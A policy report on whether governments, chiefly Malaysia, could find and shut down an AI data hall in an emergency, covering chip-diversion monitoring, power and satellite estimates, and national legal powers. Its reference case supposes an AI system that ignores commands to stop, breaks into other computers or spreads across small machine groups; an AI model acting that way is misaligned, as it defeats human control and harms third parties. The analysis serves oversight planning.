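In November 2026, Malaysia was considering a monitoring law that would require applicants to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many GPUs they are bringing in, according to AsiaOne. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani wants to ensure that chips under US restrictions are imported for use in Malaysia, not for re-export. The concern is diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips, or access to them, to a user or country not allowed to have them.

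Reports differ on who would have to disclose. AsiaOne describes a duty on companies planning to build data centers, while Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* describes a duty on data-center operators to report their chip imports and power consumption. The difference matters for emergencies because a law that applied only to new applicants would leave out the 55 data centers already operating.

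The government would use power consumption to check the declared number of chips. If an operator declares 10,000 GPUs but the building draws too little power to run them, some of the chips may have left the country. Tom's Hardware sees merit in the idea but objects that chips' real power draw varies and that the plan lacks physical audits.

MITI had partly addressed the second objection a day earlier. Teoh reports that the ministry described verification visits to data centers where the Megaspeed subsidiary Speedmatrix is a tenant as part of its "regular monitoring" of the sector. Officials therefore do enter some data centers, but MITI also said that a visit did not mean it had cleared the company, so the visits probably don't include a count of the chips.

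The power check also could not detect diversion through remote access. In the Alibaba case, the chips reportedly stayed in Johor while a Chinese customer used them over the internet, so their power use would have matched an honest declaration. Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users, and neither account of the proposed law mentions such a requirement.

### From megawatts to chips

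A worked example shows how much the variation in power draw matters. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 AI chips. Assume that each chip uses 1.4 kW at full load, including its share of the server's other components. Assume also that the building has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3. PUE is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so this building needs another 0.3 W for cooling and other overheads for every watt of computing. At full load, the meter should read:

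10,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.3 = 18.2 MW

If 2,000 of the chips are missing, it should read:

8,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.3 = 14.6 MW

But the full 10,000 chips would also draw 14.6 MW if they ran at 80% of full load (assuming PUE stays the same). An official who sees 14.6 MW on the meter therefore can't tell whether some chips have been smuggled away or all of them are there and running below full load.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The other two inputs are also uncertain. The table shows how many chips the same 14.6 MW reading would imply under different assumptions.

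| Power per chip, with server share | PUE | Load | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 kW | 1.3 | 100% | 8,000 |
| 1.4 kW | 1.3 | 80% | 10,000 |
| 1.4 kW | 1.3 | 60% | 13,300 |
| 1.4 kW | 1.2 | 100% | 8,700 |
| 1.4 kW | 1.4 | 100% | 7,400 |
| 2.4 kW | 1.3 | 100% | 4,700 |

The PUE values of 1.2 and 1.4 are the defaults in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which uses 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. A 120 MW site under construction in Johor has an advertised PUE of 1.35, according to Data Center Map's *Epoch Digital EMY1*. (Epoch Digital has no evident connection to Epoch AI.) The 2.4 kW in the last row is a hypothetical figure for a newer chip that uses more power.

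The 1.4 kW figure is plausible for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the first two buildings of a large Johor campus had 50 MW of electricity for computing and the equivalent of 34,000 H100s, or about 1.47 kW per H100. This is a weak check because Epoch usually calculates the number of chips from the power.

Meter readings also can't reveal smuggling on the scale that customs has found. If the 72 seized servers held eight chips each, a common design, they contained 576 chips. Removing that many from the 10,000-chip site would lower its full-load draw by about 1 MW, or 6%, which ordinary variation in power use would easily hide.

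More detailed data would help separate the two cases, and peak readings are better evidence than averages. If the site ever drew 17 MW, 8,000 chips of the assumed type could not account for it. A year without such a peak would prove less, but officials could ask the tenant to run everything at full load for an hour while they watched the meter. A tenant determined to cheat could still pass this test by plugging in old servers or electric heaters.

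Submeters on each row of racks would separate the AI chips' power use from that of the cooling and of other tenants, such as the banks and the hospital group in the reference case. The tenant's usage logs would show whether the chips were idle. The most direct evidence would come from an inspector checking the serial numbers on delivery invoices against a random sample of chips in the hall. The inspector would need a right of entry but could avoid most of the arithmetic.

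Smuggling chips out of a building makes it draw less power than expected, but in an emergency officials would be looking for undeclared chips, which make it draw more. The layout may also matter more than the chip count, since officials have to find one hall. Submetering each hall would help with both smuggling checks and emergencies, and submeters are easier to install before a building opens.

### The search for illegal miners

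Malaysia has experience looking for hidden computers used to mine cryptocurrency. These specialized machines run around the clock, performing calculations that earn their operators bitcoin or another digital currency. Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator follows rules on matters such as registration and energy efficiency, according to The Standard's *Illegal crypto mining drained $1 bn of Malaysian power*. But many miners bypass the electricity meter. The electricity utility TNB first found this in 2018, when it counted 610 cases.

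Between 2020 and August 2025, the Malaysian utility TNB identified 13,827 premises that were illegally using electricity to mine cryptocurrency, and it lost RM4.57 billion (about US$1.1 billion) of electricity to such use (The Vibes, *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining*, 2025). Its response included monitoring with smart meters (The Block, *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining*, 2025) and building a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises (TechNave, *Illegal bitcoin mining costs TNB RM4.57 billion in electricity losses*).

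*Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025) describes drones used to find unusual heat and handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use. Some investigations began when neighbors complained about strange bird sounds, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the noise of their machines. Malaysian police raided sites with energy regulators and anti-graft authorities during 2025, according to DW, and in November the government set up a task force across several agencies.

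It is hard to say how well the campaign worked, because the totals do not show how long miners typically operated before TNB found them, how many premises it disconnected or how many it missed. The totals do allow a rough estimate of the problem's size. The average loss was about RM330,000 per site. At an assumed price of RM0.45 per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for an 84 kW load for a year, about what 46 AI chips draw in the worked example. Together, the miners would have drawn an average of about 200 MW over the whole period, half of what all of Malaysia's data centers drew in December 2024. They escaped notice by spreading that load over thousands of small premises.

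By contrast, TNB knows where a licensed data-center campus is from the start, because the owner needs the utility to connect it. Stolen electricity leaves a gap between what the utility supplies and what it bills, which gives the utility a strong financial reason to investigate. A campus that pays its bills leaves no gap, whatever its tenants are computing. Heat-sensing drones would not reveal what the tenants are computing either, because everyone expects a data center to be hot.

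The campaign is therefore good evidence that Malaysian agencies can find small hidden sites and raid them jointly, given months or years. It provides little evidence about whether they could identify one tenant's workload in a known building within a day. Its methods would be more relevant if an AI system had spread to many small groups of machines, but they would be far too slow for the reference case.

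### What outsiders can see

Researchers abroad have mapped some of these data centers without any official access. Epoch AI starts from news reports and company announcements, then looks for the building in satellite images. Large AI data centers usually have rows of cooling units on or around the building, a line of backup generators and a substation nearby. Researchers count the cooling units, and sometimes the fans on each one, to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the power of the computers inside, and then the number of chips:

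Chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

The overhead for recent Nvidia systems is about 1.74, so a chip rated at 0.8 kW needs about 1.4 kW in total.

The method works fairly well for power. Epoch thinks its estimate of a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. When it counted seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Nebraska, its estimate of their cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. The chip numbers are less certain, since Epoch often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

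Coverage is a bigger problem. Epoch's database has grown from 13 sites, all in the US, to 99, which Epoch estimates hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Sites under 100 MW are the most likely to be missing. East Africa's data centers together draw less than 100 MW, so an official in Nairobi would learn little from this approach.

Johor's data centers are easier to study from overhead images. Epoch estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya campus has 473 MW of computing power, but lists the owner of its chips as unknown. DayOne's own page, *Green Malaysia Data Center*, gives 390 MW across Nusajaya and a second campus. The difference may be mostly due to timing, because Epoch's total includes four buildings that looked nearly complete in April 2026 and that it assumed would be running at full capacity six months later. TNB, the electric utility, could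 resolve the discrepancy with its meter readings.

Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) identifies a 72 MW site across the strait in Indonesia that the American company Oracle uses. Epoch concluded that the site's third building had opened, based partly on a video posted by the operator that showed fans turning. Epoch cites no permits for either the Johor or the Batam site. In the US, permits for diesel generators often list the address, the owner and the generators' capacity, but Epoch warns that the publication of permits varies widely by country.

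The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are better for following construction than for discovering sites or monitoring them once they are running. The images can show that an announcement is inaccurate. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Images taken before the roof is on can also show how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

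Overhead images can also help officials check whether a developer is complying with its permits. In Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI data center that had been offered permits for 15. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. Malaysian or Brazilian officials could make the same comparison using their own permit files, which foreign researchers may not have. They would need to do this in advance, because an image won't help them identify a tenant during an emergency.

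The federation also notes that no single public database covers all data centers, and that commercial directories vary in completeness and accuracy. Some governments may keep a full national register, though the conflicting counts from Malaysia's ministries suggest that those ministries do not share one. A register would not have to be public to be useful in an emergency, and there are security reasons to keep it private. Without one, officials could have to rely on directories such as Data Center Map, which places the 120 MW Johor site in an industrial park at Gelang Patah but withholds its exact location.

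## Legal powers to enter, demand records and order a stop

Once officials have matched a warning to a building, they need legal authority to make its owner hand over the lease, let them in and shut down a data hall. Cybersecurity law is the obvious place to look for that authority, although legislators wrote it mostly to keep important computers running.

### Which data centers the cybersecurity laws cover

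Malaysia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* took effect on 26 August 2024, according to NACSA, the national cybersecurity agency. Its heaviest duties apply to owners and operators of "national critical information infrastructure", meaning computer systems whose disruption would harm a service essential to the country's security, economy, public health or similar interests. The act lists 11 sectors, and in each one an organization called the sector lead designates the companies and agencies that own or operate such systems. One sector is "information, communication and digital", so a data center could qualify.

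When deciding on designation, a sector lead has to consider what Malaysia would lose if the computers stopped. It might lose very little if they are AI chips rented to a foreign company. In the reference case, the danger comes from the computers continuing to run, which is not a ground for designation.

Kenya's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act* (2018) has the same gap. The director of the National Computer and Cybercrimes Co-ordination Committee designates a system as critical if disrupting it would interrupt services such as water and health care, harm the economy or national security, cause mass casualties or disrupt the money market. The statute joins these five conditions with "and", so a literal reading would require a system to meet them all, though a court would probably treat them as alternatives. Indonesia's 2022 presidential regulation on vital information infrastructure also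 classifies systems by the harm that disrupting them would do.

Chile's Law 21.663 of 2024 probably covers more private data centers. It includes digital infrastructure and outsourced IT services among essential services, so a commercial data center likely has some duties even if it isn't individually designated. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ANCI), which the law created, can also classify a company as an "operator of vital importance", with heavier duties. In some cases ANCI may consider the company's exposure to incidents and how serious the consequences would be. Considering these factors comes closer to assessing whether the computers are dangerous, although the company must still meet a disruption test.

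The gap may be narrower in the reference case, because the building also serves a hospital group and several banks. The Malaysian act's definition of a computer system includes industrial control systems, which data centers use to run their power and cooling. If the control system failed, the banks and hospitals could go offline, so a sector lead could designate the building's owner for that reason. This argument would not apply to a campus with only AI customers, which is the kind of project Malaysia now favors.

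A Malaysian sector lead could in principle designate the owner on the day of the warning, since the act sets no waiting period. Kenya's procedure has more steps. Under the *Critical Information Infrastructure and Cybercrime Management Regulations* (2024), the committee consults the owner and sends a recommendation to the National Security Council, and the director publishes a notice in the official gazette. The director then has up to seven days to notify the owner and up to 30 more to issue directives. Officials would have to rush every step to finish in a day.

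Licensing could give officials another way to control data centers. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *A comprehensive guide to Malaysia’s new Cyber Security Act 2024 and regulations* (2024) explains that the license created by the Malaysian act is for cybersecurity providers. The government requires this license for security monitoring and for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems. Cloud services come under an older law, the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. Since 2022 the communications regulator has required cloud providers to hold a class license, a light form of licensing close to registration. A tenant that sells computing from a hall in Johor could well need a class license, but a landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling is less likely to.

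### Demanding records

Malaysia's strongest power is to demand information. NACSA's chief executive can send a written notice to "any person" who probably has information relevant to the agency's work, whether or not they have been designated. The deadline is whatever the notice specifies, which could be an hour. The notice overrides other legislation, and a recipient who complies cannot be sued for breaking a confidentiality clause. A recipient who doesn't have a requested document must name the last person known to have had it.

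In the reference case, the first notice would go to the data center's owner and the second to the tenant. If the tenant has no staff in Malaysia, the second notice may fail, because the act applies abroad only to matters concerning critical infrastructure that is at least partly in Malaysia.

The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice is RM200,000 (about US$49,000), three years in prison, or both. The fine alone would not deter a large AI company, because a hall with 10,000 H100s earns that much in about 40 minutes at the global average rental price. Prison is a more serious threat, since prosecutors can charge a company's directors and managers personally.

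In Kenya, investigators generally need a court order. A police officer can apply for one that makes a company produce stored data or makes a service provider identify a subscriber. The act's definition of a service provider includes companies that process or store data for others, so it should cover a cloud company renting a data hall in Nairobi. Without a court order, an officer can still serve a notice requiring the recipient to preserve traffic data, which shows where communications came from and went, and to disclose enough of it to identify the other providers along the route.

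The Kenyan committee can also request address and routing records from the companies that run the country's international internet gateways. Those records could help officials match an IP address in a warning to a building, or at least to the company that serves it.

Indonesia's system is broader but slower. Under a 2020 ministerial regulation, private operators of electronic systems must register and give officials access to systems and data for supervision or law enforcement. Operators have five calendar days to respond to a request. The registration duty covers services offered in Indonesia, so it may not apply to a data hall in Batam that serves only customers abroad.

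Chile requires providers of essential services to send ANCI an early warning within three hours of learning of a significant incident, while Kenya allows 24 hours. Malaysia's *Cyber Security (Notification of Cyber Security Incident) Regulations 2024* require designated entities to report "immediately". But these rules are mainly for victims, and a data center operator whose tenant's AI is attacking somebody else might see nothing wrong with its own systems.

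By the end of 2025, neither Brazil nor Mexico had a general cybersecurity statute covering private companies. Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, generally requires a court order before a provider hands over connection logs. Mexican prosecutors similarly must rely on criminal procedure.

### Entering the building

Under Malaysia's Cyber Security Act, police officers, and other officials whom the minister authorizes, can enter premises with a magistrate's warrant, by force if necessary. They can enter without a warrant if waiting for one would harm the investigation. Inside, they can demand passwords and decryption keys and seal equipment that is too big to take away.

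However, officers must be investigating an offense under the act. Most of those offenses are failures to cooperate with the authorities, and none covers losing control of an AI system. Officers would therefore need a roundabout route, in which NACSA sends the tenant a notice with a short deadline, the tenant ignores it, and officers enter the hall to look for evidence that the tenant failed to comply. They may have to switch the servers off before sealing them. A court might accept this use of the power, but the power exists to secure evidence, and officers would have no reason to use it against a tenant who answered every question promptly.

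The act also gives officers "all the powers necessary" to investigate a cybersecurity incident. An official could read this broadly, as permission to enter without suspecting an offense. The next section weakens that reading because it specifies when officers may enter by force, which would probably be unnecessary if the general wording were enough.

Officials who act on a forged warning can be sued for carrying out their duties only if they acted in bad faith and without reasonable cause. This protection should make them more willing to act before they have confirmed every detail of a warning.

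Kenyan law covers data centers more clearly, because its definition of "premises" includes a space where someone maintains data and makes it available to users over a network. But officers need a court warrant, and they must either want the data for a criminal investigation or believe that someone obtained it through a crime. The offense of unauthorized access requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized. A company whose AI breaks into other computers against the company's wishes may have had no such intent. Reasonable suspicion might still be enough for a warrant at the start, when nobody knows whether the loss of control was an accident.

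Kenyan auditors have the right to enter designated infrastructure, but only after 30 days' notice. The 2024 regulations also allow an audit at any time when there is an imminent threat, and require owners to give authorized people prompt access during an incident. It is unclear whether the notice period still applies in such cases, though owners would presumably argue that it does.

Mexico's national code of criminal procedure sets an unusually helpful deadline by giving a judge six hours to decide on a prosecutor's request for a search warrant. If prosecutors could show a suspected crime, they could plausibly enter a building in Querétaro on the day of the warning.

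Kenya may gain an inspector with a more suitable mandate. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a new AI commissioner could inspect premises, systems and records, demand information from AI providers and issue enforcement notices. The commissioner would not have to show that a system was critical infrastructure. The Senate gave the bill its first reading in April 2026. The digest describes duties for companies that provide or deploy AI, not for landlords, so it is unclear whether the commissioner could give orders to the building's owner.

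### Ordering a stop

NACSA's chief executive must send an officer to investigate before issuing an order about an incident. If the officer finds that an incident has occurred, the chief executive may issue a directive on the measures needed to respond. The act sets no minimum time for any of these steps. Ignoring the directive carries the same penalty as ignoring an information notice.

The directive goes to the designated entity that owns or operates the affected system. If the AI workload broke into a designated bank, NACSA could tell the bank how to defend itself. It could not use this power on the hall where the attack came from unless a sector lead had also designated that hall's owner or tenant. An incident must also involve an act "without lawful authority". Breaking into another company's computers would qualify, but an AI that merely ignored commands to stop while running on servers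 its operator had rented might not.

A government lawyer might try another part of the Cyber Security Act, which requires the chief executive to issue directives on national cybersecurity to designated entities, government bodies "or any other person". That wording alone would cover any data center, but the act defines a directive as one issued to ensure compliance with the act, and it sets no specific penalty for ignoring one outside the incident procedure. An owner who wanted to resist would therefore have a good case, though a cooperative owner could use the directive to justify the shutdown to angry tenants.

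The Communications and Multimedia Act may be a better basis. In a public emergency, or in the interest of public safety, the king or an authorized minister can suspend a communications license, take temporary control of the licensee's services or withdraw their use. This power applies whether or not the service is critical. If the tenant in the reference case had a cloud license, a minister could probably use this power to stop the workload, although the tenant could dispute whether one foreign warning amounted to a matter of public safety.

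Kenya has several relevant provisions, and the one that mentions isolation is the weakest. It lets the committee "propose", but not order, the isolation of computers that someone appears to have attacked or disrupted, so it covers the victims' computers.

The Kenyan director has a stronger power to take "necessary steps to secure any critical infrastructure without reference to the entity" that runs it. The director may not have to designate the infrastructure first, because the act also defines critical infrastructure in general terms, as facilities and services essential to Kenyans' health, safety, security or economic well-being. A hall serving foreign AI customers would be hard to fit within even that definition. The director could more plausibly argue that cutting off the hall would secure the hospital and the banks in the same building.

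Kenya's closest equivalent to a shutdown order comes from the *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, 2025*, in force since 4 November 2025. It allows a law enforcement officer or designated expert to ask a court for the "closure or deactivation" of a computer system. The officer must believe that someone is using the system to promote unlawful activities, sexual content involving a minor, terrorism, or religious extremism and cultism. An AI that breaks into other computers is acting unlawfully, but calling that "promoting" unlawful activities is a stretch. The amendment sets no deadline for the court. A warrant might work just as well, because under the original act, seizing data can include making a computer system inaccessible.

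The same amendment allowed the committee to order websites and apps blocked without going to court. The High Court struck that power down on 2 July 2026. It found that the power violated freedom of religion, expression and the media, according to *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act* (Gichigi, 2026). ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026), a statement from the winning side, emphasizes the lack of judicial oversight. Digital Policy Alert's summary of the ruling (2026) lists two provisions as unconstitutional. Neither is the provision on closing computer systems, which requires a court order.

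The ruling was about speech, so it doesn't automatically prevent an official from stopping an AI workload without a court order. But Kenyan judges have cut back the law twice in a year. In March the Court of Appeal struck down the law's "fake news" sections but upheld other provisions, according to CPJ's *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026). A careful official would therefore seek a court order first, even at night.

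Kenya's new National Cybersecurity Agency doesn't seem to change this. President William Ruto created it in May 2026, and its chair took office in August (Ouma, 2026, *Martin Koyabe appointed non-executive chairperson for Cybersecurity Agency*). The agency will assess private networks and audit designated infrastructure, but the functions listed in *Kenya establishes National Cybersecurity Agency to safeguard critical digital infrastructure* (The Eastleigh Voice, 2026) do not include shutting anything down.

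In Chile, ANCI can issue binding instructions, and operators of vital importance must act quickly to contain an incident, if necessary by restricting access to their systems. Fines can reach 40,000 monthly tax units, or about US$3 million, roughly 60 times the Malaysian maximum. It is unclear whether ANCI could instruct an operator to switch off a customer that was harming somebody else, though the duty to contain an incident's spread would support the argument that it could.

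Indonesia and Brazil have shown that they can act quickly against online services. In July 2022, Indonesia blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the gaming platform Steam for failing to register. In August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice gave the social network X 24 hours to name a legal representative, and two days later ordered internet providers to block it. But blocking only keeps people in the country from reaching a service. The servers keep running, so a block would not stop a data hall in Batam or Ceará from serving customers abroad. Indonesia could add a more suitable power through its pending cybersecurity bill.

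Brazil's data protection authority has come closer to stopping an AI workload. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or be fined R$50,000 a day. The order applied to Meta's use of the data, wherever its servers were. But an AI emergency may not involve Brazilians' personal data, and the authority would then have no basis for an order.

### Electricity, environmental and emergency law

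Some of the clearest powers to close a running facility are in environmental law. Chile's environmental enforcement agency can seal equipment when there is a risk of imminent harm to the environment or human health. It can also halt a plant's operation with an environmental court's approval. Mexican environmental inspectors can temporarily close a site that poses an imminent ecological risk. Kenyan inspectors can order the immediate closure of a polluting establishment with their director general's written approval. These powers apply to any private company, including one that provides no essential service.

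Running an AI model doesn't in itself pollute, though an inspector might find a genuine violation involving a data center's diesel generators. Without a violation, an order to stop on environmental grounds would be a pretext, and a court could overturn it on that ground, but the servers would have been off for days by then. Some officials might accept that outcome in a real emergency, but a government that did this once would have a harder time attracting investors and might owe the owner compensation.

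Fire-safety and electricity law have similar limits. Fire officers can typically close a building that endangers the people in it. Malaysia's electricity law allows the utility to disconnect premises where it finds evidence of tampering, as it did with the cryptocurrency miners. Neither fire officers nor the utility would have a reason to act against a data center with a valid fire certificate and a paid electricity bill.

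Emergency powers can cover almost anything. During the emergency that Malaysia declared in January 2021 over COVID-19, an ordinance allowed the government to take temporary possession of buildings and movable property. But declaring a national emergency over one rented data hall would be extreme, and the prime minister would have to persuade the king within hours. Brazil's constitution has a more proportionate rule that requires no declaration of emergency. When there is imminent public danger, the competent authority may use private property and compensate the owner later for any damage. The rule refers to using property, so an official would have to argue that this includes switching it off.

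### Who decides in Johor

Since 2024, a state committee in Johor has vetted applications to build data centers. It rejected nearly 30% of them in its first months. Under Malaysia's constitution, states control land and supervise local councils, which grant planning permission. The federal government is responsible for electricity, communications, trade and internal security, and shares responsibility for water supply with the states.

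Johor's best-known rule shows how much a state can decide and how easily it can choose the wrong measure. The state announced in November 2025 that it would no longer approve "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers, on the grounds that they use too much water. The tiers come from the Uptime Institute, an organization that certifies data centers, and they measure redundancy:

- Tier I has one path for power and cooling and no spare equipment.
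- Tier II adds some spare equipment.
- Tier III allows staff to service any part without shutting down the computers.
- Tier IV keeps running through any single equipment failure.

None of the tiers limits how much water a data center uses. That depends mostly on the cooling method and the climate, so a Tier IV site with evaporative cooling can use far more than a Tier I site cooled by air. A developer could meet the rule by buying more generators and chillers without saving any water, though officials may have meant the tiers as shorthand for older or cheaper designs. The rule might also exclude some AI data centers, since a training run can resume after a power cut and some developers accept less redundancy to save money. It favors buildings that keep running when part of the power supply fails, and these are somewhat harder to switch off in an emergency.

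The committee could do more for emergency response by attaching conditions to its approvals. It could require a submeter for each hall, an up-to-date list of tenants and a manager who can be reached by phone at night. Once a site is open, federal bodies hold the records, notices and licenses, and a foreign government might send its warning to any of these bodies.

The National Cyber Security Committee is the natural body to decide who acts. The prime minister chairs it, and it can meet by video with a quorum of five. Its members include the police chief and the ministers for communications, home affairs and digital matters. The energy minister, the states and the trade minister, whose ministry has led on data centers, have no seats by right. The committee can invite them, but they would be left out if nobody remembered to do so. Kenya's cybercrime committee also has no seat for energy officials.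 It normally requires seven days' written notice of a meeting, though its chair can call a special one.

### Stopping a project before it opens

Courts and regulators have halted data centers, but mostly ones that had not yet been built. The best-known case is Google's second Santiago site, at Cerrillos, which Chilean authorities approved in 2020. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit because the review had not properly considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google later said it would restart the permit process with a design that did not rely on water for cooling.

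The ruling shows that Chilean judges will rule against a very large investor, but it is poor evidence that they could stop a running data center. Google had not built the site, so there were no tenants to protect, no servers to disconnect and no workload that might move elsewhere. The project also stopped without enforcement, because Google could not lawfully build without a valid permit. At a running site, the servers stay on until somebody acts. The court case also took years, while the reference case allows one day.

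Permit disputes can produce information that officials need later. In Uruguay, a researcher went to court to make the environment ministry reveal how much water Google's planned data center would use. A ministry could demand that figure and a list of tenants before signing the permit. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law would similarly require chip numbers.

### Powers by country

The table shows how each country's law applies to a private hall that is full of AI chips and has only foreign customers. The penalties listed are the maximum for refusing to cooperate.

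| Country | Who may enter | Who may demand records | Who may order a stop | Penalty | Is the hall covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Police and authorized officers, without a warrant if urgent, for offenses under the cybersecurity act | NACSA, from anyone, by a deadline it sets | NACSA, for designated entities; a minister, for communications licensees in an emergency | RM200,000 and three years in prison | For records, yes; for a stop, only if designated or licensed |
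| Kenya | Police and designated experts, with a warrant | A court; police alone for some traffic data | A court, on limited grounds; the committee's director, for critical infrastructure | KSh5 million (about US$39,000) and three years for obstructing a search; KSh50 million for a company | By warrants, yes; by the director's power, probably not |
| Indonesia | Officials, through registered operators' duty to give access | Officials, within five days | The communications ministry, mainly by blocking access | Fines, suspension or blocking | Doubtful |
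| Chile | Environmental inspectors; police with a warrant | ANCI | Possibly ANCI; the environmental agency, with a court's approval | About US$3 million for vital operators | Probably, as digital infrastructure |
| Brazil | Police, with a warrant | Mostly courts | Courts; the data protection authority, where personal data is involved | Often a daily fine, set case by case | Only by general law |
| Mexico | Prosecutors and police, with a warrant that a judge must decide on within six hours | Prosecutors, often with a judge's approval | Environmental inspectors, for ecological risks | Depends on the law used | Only by general law |

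## Foreign tenants, remote users and controls held abroad

Officials can make little use of powers to demand records and order a stop if they don't know whom to address. A data hall in Johor may have a Malaysian owner, a tenant from Singapore and an end user in China. In November 2026, a scandal over AI chips tested how much Malaysia's government knew about such arrangements. Officials had to answer who was using the computers and what the government could do about it, as they would in an emergency, though in this case nobody had lost control of an AI system.

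### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in other companies' data centers and installs servers and AI chips that it imports itself, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). According to the New York Times report about Alibaba, some of those chips were in YTL's data center in Johor. Speedmatrix also rented 18 MW from DayOne, the owner of the large Nusajaya campus, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). At 1.4 kW per chip, 18 MW could run nearly 13,000 H100s, or about 10,000 if that power also has to cover cooling.

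US authorities had suspected since 2024 that Megaspeed was routing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to the company. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site inspection and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the affair became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned after admitting a relationship with that former Megaspeed executive.

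The Malaysian government's position changed several times over the next nine days. On 10 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", according to Teoh. Two days later, he said there were no plans to open an investigation. If the company had bought the GPUs for its own use in the data centers, he told reporters, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", AsiaOne reports.

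On 13 November, the trade ministry, MITI, announced its check with customs and denied that its routine "verification visits" had cleared Speedmatrix of wrongdoing. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request.

That weekend the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, gave a rather different account. AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports that police had opened an investigation as early as April 2025 into US allegations that Malaysia was a transit point for diverted chips. MITI was the lead agency, and the central bank, tax authority, communications regulator and customs were also taking part. Saifuddin did not say whether police had found any evidence.

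By 18 November, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The minister, Johari, still had no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centers had broken US rules by re-exporting chips, and wanted to see shipping manifests before going further, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." The customs check was still under way the next day, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026).

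These statements may be consistent. The police could have been looking into smuggling in general, without a file on Speedmatrix, and the US complaint that Saifuddin mentioned may not have named the company. But police had been sending updates to MITI, so the minister who told reporters there was no investigation of Speedmatrix also headed the ministry leading a closely related one. In mid-November, a foreign government with an urgent warning would have had trouble telling from the ministers' remarks which Malaysian office was responsible.

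Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes US export controls extremely seriously. YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). Nobody has publicly shown that Speedmatrix's chips left Malaysia, but if the New York Times is right about Alibaba, the company could use them without their leaving the country.

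### What Malaysian rules cover

Johari's remark about not seeing a law to use fairly described the rules. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export such chips, and lying to customs about them is an offense under the Customs Act 1967. Both rules concern hardware that crosses a border. Importing servers requires no permit, so a tenant that declares them truthfully, runs them in Malaysia and rents them over the internet to a customer in China breaks neither rule.

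Teoh reports that people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 GW, or roughly 700 MW, serves the Chinese market. Data centers don't have to disclose their end users, so the government has no register to check this estimate against.

A disclosure duty would have to fall on the right company. In the Alibaba case, a duty on the building's owner would have identified Speedmatrix, whose name MITI already had, while a duty on Speedmatrix would have identified Alibaba, if the press report is correct. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so the people running the programs could have been its customers. In an emergency, officials would need each company in this chain to have a current customer list and a phone number that someone answers at night. They would not need the whole chain in a government database, where it would soon be out of date.

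Nvidia has required more of some Malaysian data centers than the Malaysian government has. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners, which include YTL, to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. The cap is a commercial condition, and a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Malaysian officials who wanted the customer information would have to ask Nvidia or the partner for it.

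The Malaysian government therefore knew who the tenant was and which buildings it rented space in, and had sent people to visit those buildings. That is more oversight than the lack of a monitoring law might suggest. But the government has given no sign that it knew about the reported end user before the newspaper's reporters did.

### The US rule on remote access

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, issued a rule aimed at this kind of rental. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later and sets two separate license requirements, one based on who uses a data center and the other on where it is.

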